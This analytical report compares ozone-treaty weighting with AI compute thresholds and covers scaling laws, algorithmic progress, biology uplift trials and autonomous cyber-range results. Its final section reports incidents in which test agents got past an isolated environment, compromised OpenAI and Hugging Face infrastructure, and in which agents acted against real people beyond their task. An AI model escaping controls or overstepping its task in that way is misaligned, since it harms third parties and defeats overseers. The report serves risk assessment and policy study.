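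The ozone hole probably still helped to bring the treaty about. Andersen and colleagues write that activists, executives, officials and scientists all responded to it, and people can act on an alarming observation before anyone has explained it. Benedick, who wrote a book about the negotiations, may have had some reason to make the negotiators look bold. In a 2001 address he called the science of the time "speculative" but also said that the consequences of ozone depletion were "strikingly clear for the negotiators". The two statements are compatible if he meant that negotiators thought they knew what would happen if the ozone layer thinned badly, but didn't know whether it would.

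### What the negotiators could calculate

The models at Würzburg produced fairly similar results under the same assumptions. One case assumed that industrial countries froze CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1986 level, that 80 percent of their use complied, and that most use in developing countries continued to grow. The models predicted that ozone would fall by between 6.1 and 10.2 percent by 2050. A true worldwide freeze at or below projected 1990 levels, covering CFC-113 and two halons as well, would keep the loss below 2 percent. The predicted loss depended more on what governments chose to control and who complied than on which model was used.

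The scientists warned the negotiators that agreement between the models did not mean they were accurate. The models treated the chemistry in much the same way, so an error there could shift all the forecasts together. No one had adequately checked any of the models against the real atmosphere. Scientists soon learned from the ozone hole how large a shared error could be.

### Stable ratios and uncertain totals

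The treaty gave each substance a fixed ODP except halon-2402, whose value the original annex listed as "to be determined". A note in the annex calls the ODPs "estimates based on existing knowledge" that will be "reviewed and revised periodically". Even so, the ODPs for the main gases have held up far better than the forecasts of how much ozone would be lost overall.

An ozone depletion potential (ODP) is a ratio, so errors common to all the gases cancel. Between 1979 and 1984 the Academy's forecast of ozone loss fell from 16.5 percent to about 3 percent. If the whole change came from a lower estimate of the damage done by each chlorine atom, that estimate would have fallen by about four-fifths, and the ODP of CFC-12 would not have changed.

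According to UNEP's figures, emissions in 1985 were roughly 300,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 430,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 130,000 tonnes of CFC-113. With the treaty's weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, these add up to the equivalent of 834,000 tonnes of CFC-11. With the 2022 values of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.82, the total is about 729,000. Thirty-five years of research changed the weighted total for the three main CFCs by about 13 percent, while the Academy had changed its forecast of the damage more than fivefold in five years.

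The treaty's weights are less accurate for CFC-114, whose weight is far too high, and for halon-1301, whose weight of 10 is about a third below Velders and Daniel's value. The cancellation fails for halons because a bromine atom destroys a different amount of ozone from a chlorine atom, and chemists can revise one figure without the other. It isn't exact even among CFCs, because they break up at different heights, so a change in the chemistry below 30 kilometres affects them unequally.

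The ozone hole is a harder test for the weights because it revealed chemistry that nobody had included when calculating them. Accounting for these reactions, which occur on cloud particles, greatly increased the estimated damage per chlorine atom. But the reactions release chlorine from the same inactive compounds whichever CFC it first came from, so the ratios between the main CFCs stayed much the same. They did shift somewhat, because the air over Antarctica is older than the air over the middle latitudes, and gases that break up slowly have had more time to release their chlorine.

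Stable ratios were enough for exchanges between CFCs, but negotiators couldn't use them to decide how deep the cuts should be, because the ODPs would have been the same whatever the size of the cut. The planned cut grew from 20 percent to 50 percent between May and September 1987, before the aircraft results came out.

Governments had something closer to an absolute target only after the treaty. Benedick writes that the new studies showed the Antarctic ozone hole would be permanent if chlorine and bromine merely stopped increasing. Chlorine was then at about 3 parts per billion and rising. To close the hole, chlorine would have to return to 2 parts per billion or less, as in the early 1970s, which required a near-complete phase-out. He describes 2 parts per billion as a threshold, below which chlorine had tripled from its natural level "with no impact whatsoever on ozone". That claim is probably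 too strong, because the modelling studies that Dreyfus and colleagues cite found that ozone losses over Antarctica rise almost in proportion to emissions of long-lived gases, and natural year-to-year variation could have hidden small early losses.

### From ozone to skin cancer

Ozone loss harms people mainly by letting more of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation reach the ground, where it damages DNA and causes many skin cancers. A rule of thumb in the Los Angeles Times (1986) was that ultraviolet radiation rises by about 2 percent for every 1 percent loss of ozone. The direction of the effect is basic physics, because laboratories can measure how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength. The size varies with latitude and altitude, and with how one weights the wavelengths, since ozone blocks the shorter, more damaging ones more strongly.

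Antarctica provides a rough check on the rule, which predicts an 80 percent rise in radiation for a 40 percent loss of ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cited in *A Hole in the Sky*, says ultraviolet radiation at the ground there can double while the hole is open. In 1987, though, nobody had measured any such rise where most people live. Benedick says the few measurements available showed a fall in ultraviolet-B. Clouds and air pollution also block ultraviolet-B, so a short record from a few stations was weak evidence about the ozone layer either way.

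The next link is a dose-response relation, which is the amount of harm caused by each amount of exposure. The Academy's 1982 report estimated that every 1 percent loss of ozone would cause an additional 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times. The same report projected that CFCs would destroy 5 to 9 percent of the ozone. If cancers rise in proportion to the loss, that means 60,000 to 270,000 additional cases. The 1979 forecast of a 16.5 percent loss would give 198,000 to 495,000, and the 1984 forecast of 2 to 4 percent would give 24,000 to 120,000. The highest of these figures is about 20 times the lowest. Uncertainty about ozone accounts for a factor of about eight, and uncertainty about cancer for another factor of two and a half.

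Researchers can estimate how sunlight affects skin cancer rates by comparing sunnier and less sunny places, but the people who live there also differ in skin colour, clothing and time spent outdoors. Skin cancer can take decades to appear, so today's cases partly reflect how people behaved long ago. Behaviour can also change in response to the danger. Benedick recalls that opponents of the treaty within the Reagan administration claimed people could solve the problem with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed this, but any forecast of skin cancers has to assume how much people will protect themselves from the sun.

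### The world without the treaty

Later researchers used better models to estimate what the treaty prevented. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3 percent a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the simulation during summer in the northern middle latitudes.

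These losses are far larger than any the Academy forecast, for two main reasons. The model includes the reactions on cloud particles, which in the simulation eventually destroy ozone over the tropics as well. It also assumes that production keeps growing, whereas the calculations that Cicerone describes held CFC emissions at their 1975 level. The growth rate is a guess about economics. UNEP's scenarios assumed that use would grow by an average of 2.5 percent a year without controls, which gives a fivefold increase over the 65 years to 2050. A rate of 3 percent gives almost a sevenfold increase. Neither rate matches the decade before the treaty very well. Emissions were stable from 1975 to 1984, as Andersen and colleagues note, because consumers and some governments turned away from CFC spray cans, and then rose quickly until 1987.

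In 2013, Arjan van Dijk and colleagues combined a model of the atmosphere with a model of skin cancer risk. They estimated that by 2030 the treaty and its amendments would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, or 14 percent of the cases that would otherwise occur. Using the 2020 version of its health model, the EPA estimated that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

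Both health estimates assume that people wouldn't change how they behave in the sun. That is reasonable for a small rise in radiation, which few people would notice, but much less plausible if summer sunlight burned skin twice as fast, because many people would cover up or stay indoors. The number of cancers avoided would then be lower than estimated, but a lifetime of avoiding the sun would also be a harm, which neither estimate includes.

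## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts a model's loss very well, where loss is the error in the model's predictions of text. It predicts general capability fairly well, at least among models from the same period. It poorly predicts whether a model can do a particular task. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls every year.

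### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

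L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, each doubling of the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the remaining parameter penalty.

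Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher, an older model, had used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on far less text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. So even in 2022, two models with equal training compute could differ noticeably in capability.

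The formula gives a loss for each of the two thresholds in current law. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 289 billion parameters.

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 18.3 trillion |
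| Loss, original fit | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Loss, corrected fit | 1.91 | 1.88 |

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Ten times the compute lowers the loss from 1.85 to 1.80, which raises the typical probability from 15.7 percent to 16.5 percent. That improvement may well come with large gains in what the model can do, but nobody can work out from the two losses whether the larger model can find an exploitable flaw in software when the smaller one can't.

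The corrected fit in the table comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), who reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the published formula didn't fit them. The reported confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that these errors occurred because their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants for print had also made the fit worse. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. They agree with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the old formula implied about 70.

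The correction raises both losses and shrinks the gap between them from about 0.05 to 0.03. An error in E moves both losses by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap, even though the standard error of E is 0.03, as large as the corrected gap. The gap, like an ODP, is therefore known more precisely than the two quantities used to calculate it.

Both fits also extend far beyond their data. Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Training Chinchilla itself took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventeenth of the European threshold. They noticed a slight curvature in the results for larger models and left it for later work.

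Developers now often deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, and that a smaller model trained on much more text is cheaper to run. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at 500 tokens per parameter, the corrected fit gives a loss of 1.93. Training at 20 tokens per parameter could reach the same loss with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A model above the European threshold may therefore predict text no better than one trained with less than half the threshold compute.

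### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By that definition, nobody can predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities are emergent, nobody can foresee them from a smooth loss curve.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to get ten tokens in a row right, with the same independent chance for each. If that chance rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. An all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then leaps, although the model is improving steadily. When Schaeffer's team replotted published results with continuous measures,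 most of the curves became smooth. They also made similar jumps appear in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable metric.

The reply hasn't ended the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that Schaeffer's team used a very strict standard for counting a result as emergent when they reported how rare emergence was. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer's team accepted that some real discontinuities could exist, and claims to have found discontinuous behaviour inside small models.

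Even if Schaeffer's team are entirely right, their argument reassures a regulator less than one might expect, because many tasks are all or nothing. Someone who needs ten steps to break into a network and gets nine of them right has not broken in. In the example, raising the reliability of each step from 70 to 90 percent raises that person's chance of success from under 3 percent to 35 percent. This jump in outcomes is real, but the argument offers a way to predict it if somebody knows the steps and has been testing them one at a time.

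### Forecasting test scores

Researchers have tried to predict scores on specific tests, either from loss or directly from compute, and they disagree about how well it works.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to read, or showed no trend. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text also reversed the conclusion about which training data helped more on a question-answering test. Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found that three behaved differently. Performance on a common-sense quiz improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other,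 where the questions had fewer answer choices.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and skipped loss altogether. Their formula relates accuracy (Q) directly to compute (C):

−log Q = A / C^α

They fitted A and α separately for each of twelve common tests, using runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on a set of school maths problems. Predicting loss first and then the score was less accurate, because the errors of the two steps compounded.

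Part of the disagreement is about the shape of the curve. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its score rose roughly in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they classed a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure. The Apple formula can fit such a rise. The studies differ more in what they held fixed. Apple's researchers trained every model in the forecasting test on the same mixture of data, with the same design and 20 tokens per parameter, and changed only the compute budget. Lourie and colleagues compared models across different data and methods. A regulator who has only a compute figure from each company is also comparing models across different data and methods, since each company has its own.

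Developers can forecast their own models better than outsiders can. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average coding performance from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, though larger models did worse on some individual problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes extrapolating from checkpoints saved during training to about four times the compute in pre-training and almost twice in later training. These methods require access to the training run and extrapolate only over short ranges of compute. The largest Apple run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/250 of the European threshold.

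### Capability in general

The evidence that compute predicts capability is stronger when researchers look at the best scores models reach and average over many tests. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models with openly available weights, released from 2022 to early 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of models with a given pre-training compute exceed. This score follows an S-shaped curve as compute rises. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard maths problems and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

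They then fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the later periods lasted only three months each and most models fall well below the best at any level of compute. Averaged over all six tests, the calibration error was 2.2 percent for the curve and 3.6 percent for a flat line that ignored compute. The stronger evidence is that the curves from the older models still lay above nearly all of 2,400 further models, some released as late as March 2026. Maths was the main exception, because the best scores kept improving at the same compute.

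The six sets of scores are also highly correlated. Three underlying factors account for about 95 percent of the variation in them, and Zhang and colleagues found that only the main one clearly rises with pre-training compute. Compute thus tracks something like general ability, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a model is better at code or at images. Some dangerous capabilities may depend on such specialised strengths.

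*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, without using any information about compute. On that scale, the best models improved at a fairly constant rate of about 0.55 units a year. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year in recent years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate, and developers were also improving their algorithms and data, so the history of leading models can't show how much of the gain came from compute.

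Controlled experiments like Apple's can isolate the effect of training compute because they change only the compute budget. More compute improves general performance when everything else stays the same, but almost everything else in the AI industry changes over a few years.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Published estimates vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, depending on how one counts the years. The method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a factor of about 6 a year, and other estimates range from 16 to 60. The table applies each rate to a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train.

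| Yearly gain | Gain over two years | Compute for the same capability two years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 times | 256 times | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a 10^25 run can match today's 10^26 model in about two years. At a factor of 6 it takes about 15 months, and at 16 to 60 it takes between seven and ten months. At the top rate, the capability of a 10^25 run, which costs about $7 million, would cost about $2,000 two years later. That is hard to believe of a model trained from scratch, but easier to believe of a small model that learns from a large one's outputs, if nobody counts the large model's compute.

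The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate measures pre-training efficiency. Test scores also reflect whatever developers do to a model after pre-training, so an estimate based on them should be higher.

The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the scale at which they are compared. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model one by one and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, these improvements accounted for a gain of less than 10 times, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another 10. Most of the remaining gain appears only at large scale. In their experiments, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was 8 times more efficient than the older LSTM design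 at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one. They extrapolated to about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. By their reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing the compute budget account for 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, algorithmic progress has helped companies with large budgets much more than it has helped anyone training small models, and the low entries in the table are too low. But the experiments behind it used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that a statistical bias may have inflated the 22,000-fold estimate about tenfold. Correcting for it would bring the rate of progress close to a factor of 2 per year.

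To keep a compute threshold tied to a fixed level of capability, a regulator would have to lower it every year by a factor that might be 2 or might be 60. An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress compounds from year to year, unlike the error in the treaty's weight for HCFC-22.

### Training after pre-training

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends. In a joint analysis, Epoch AI researchers and AI policy writers from Google DeepMind describe three problems with compute thresholds: some operations add much more capability than others, developers use compute in ways the usual counts leave out, and a model's performance also depends on the tools and computation available when people use it.

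Reasoning training is their main example of the first problem. It relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's o1 probably started from its earlier model GPT-4o and added reasoning training worth less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on hard maths problems. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The compute figures are guesses, and o1 also spends longer on each question, so training does not account for the whole gain. A cleaner case is R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which went from 10 to 71 percent on a maths competition during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute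 as pre-training.

Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. This difference can't continue for long. If reasoning training started at 10 percent of training compute and grew tenfold every five months, it would overtake pre-training in about seven months, and after that it could grow little faster than total training compute. Some of the recent surge in capability per operation may therefore be a one-time shift.

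Compute thresholds count an operation of reinforcement learning the same as any other. Chemists have measured weights for different gases, but nobody has done so for different kinds of training compute, and such weights might not be stable. Epoch AI points out that the benefit of reasoning training may depend on how good the pre-trained model already is. Similarly, part of the damage from bromine depends on how much chlorine is in the air.

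In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Most counting rules include only the student's training run. Developers also use large models to write training text for other models. Generating that text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. Unlike the European rules, the American executive order of 2023 did not count this compute.

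### Computation at use

A trained model can do better if it has more time to work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests with token budgets well above the usual ones. They let each model submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they told it whether an answer was right.

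| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

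The gains on the first two tests varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed hacking exercises in which the models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a small budget can underestimate progress between generations.

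All this takes very little computation compared with training. Generating or reading one token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, a third of the number needed to train on it. For the 289-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 10 million tokens take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. A user can therefore raise the model's score on some tasks by more than 10 points, and a threshold based on training compute would not account for the gain. In coding tests, Krajewski and colleagues found that repeated attempts improved results more for models with more training compute.

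### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch's researchers estimate that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, scores 2.65. The difference of 0.56 equals about a year of progress by the best models. Ho and colleagues also found that models with higher scores tend to complete longer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that relation, GPT-5 could handle tasks about eight times as long as GPT-4.5 could.

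Ranking these two models by training compute would probably put them in the wrong order, and a threshold set between them would have applied only to the weaker one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training compute, because GPT-5 in that setting also does much more computation for each answer. But a regulator has to deal with the model as people use it, so that extra computation is part of the problem.

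The reversal may not last. Reasoning training had become a more efficient way to improve models than more pre-training, so it made sense for developers to use less compute in total for a while. Once they have scaled up reasoning training, the best models may again be the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in models trained with close to the most compute. This is weaker than claiming that more compute means a more capable model. It is consistent with GPT-5 overtaking GPT-4.5 with less compute, as long as both are among the largest training runs of their time.

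## How well does capability predict harm?

A regulator who knew exactly what a model could do still wouldn't know how much harm to expect from it. Before anyone gets hurt, either somebody has to misuse the model or the model has to do something its operators didn't want, and then the defences have to fail. Researchers have measured some of these steps in biology and hacking, but they have almost nothing to measure for a lasting loss of human control over AI.

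### Harm compared with what?

An attacker without a language model still has search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore ask how much risk a model adds to what society already faces from existing technology, which they call marginal risk. They were writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the question applies to any model.

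Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the baseline risk without the model and the defences already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence that the model adds risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They note that these gaps don't make the studies wrong, but the studies are insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

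In its simplest form, the harm that a model adds is:

added harm = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × D

N is the number of attempted attacks, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the model. The rise from p₀ to p₁ is the model's uplift. A model might also increase D by making each successful attack worse. Capability tests provide evidence about p₁, but none about N and usually none about p₀.

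### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how often novices succeeded at harmless laboratory work with and without language models. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

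The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second has a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

Because so few people finished, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95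 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The most likely reading is that the models helped a little.

Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation between access to models and results. The evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck may have used them most.

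Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year attempted a biological attack and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with the internet alone. The expected number of successes would be 0.01 a year. An uplift of 1.42 would raise that to 0.0142, and the ends of the interval would give 0.0074 and 0.0262. But if ten times as many people also tried because of the models, the expected number would rise to 0.142. The trial couldn't measure that effect, because the researchers recruited and paid everyone who took part.

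Newer models appear more capable in their developers' own assessments. Hong and colleagues cite several reports of strong results on knowledge tests, including 2026 publications from OpenAI and Anthropic, but argue that such results may overestimate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory. Knowledge tests cover newer models, but they don't involve novices working in a laboratory.

A null result from mid-2025 can't fill that gap. Some of the participants' difficulties came from the models' mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer such errors. Other difficulties were manual. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but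 it might not help beginners much with manual technique.

The trial also tested only novices. The same model might help a trained biologist more, because an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. But the participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which would stop many novices outside the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

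### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking is easier to study, because researchers can build a network of computers and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several such networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

| Range | Results published | Model | Runs completed successfully |
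| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
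| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April figure comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May figures come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In those ranges, the models started inside the network, faced no active defenders, and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

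Zero Energy partly answered that question. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts and reports that an infrastructure fault cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. A model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

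The test still differed from a real attack in ways that favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network ran automatic protection on its machines but had no security team, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off. An error in the set-up also let the models start closer to their goal than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is quoted as saying the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a larger budget, better tools or a human helper might improve it.

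The lack of a security team matters a great deal for predicting harm, because avoiding detection seems to be a separate skill from finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The average score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra, while the score for evasion rose from 51 to 52 percent. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A single scale of hacking ability would hide the difference between the two skills, and a regulator would need to know how much each one matters against the defences that companies have.

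Models with equal test scores have also prompted very different views of the danger. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

Unlike biology, hacking produces a steady count of real attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, published after a major attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, notes that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous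 six months combined. Such figures could eventually support something like a dose-response relation, but for now they don't show which models the attackers used or how many of the attacks would have succeeded without them. Part of the November rise may also come from victims becoming more alert to AI.

### When test agents attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The models got past the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this behavior as misaligned with the models' assigned tasks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models were trying to solve the evaluation and had no malicious intent.

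The following month AISI reported an incident of its own, described further in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

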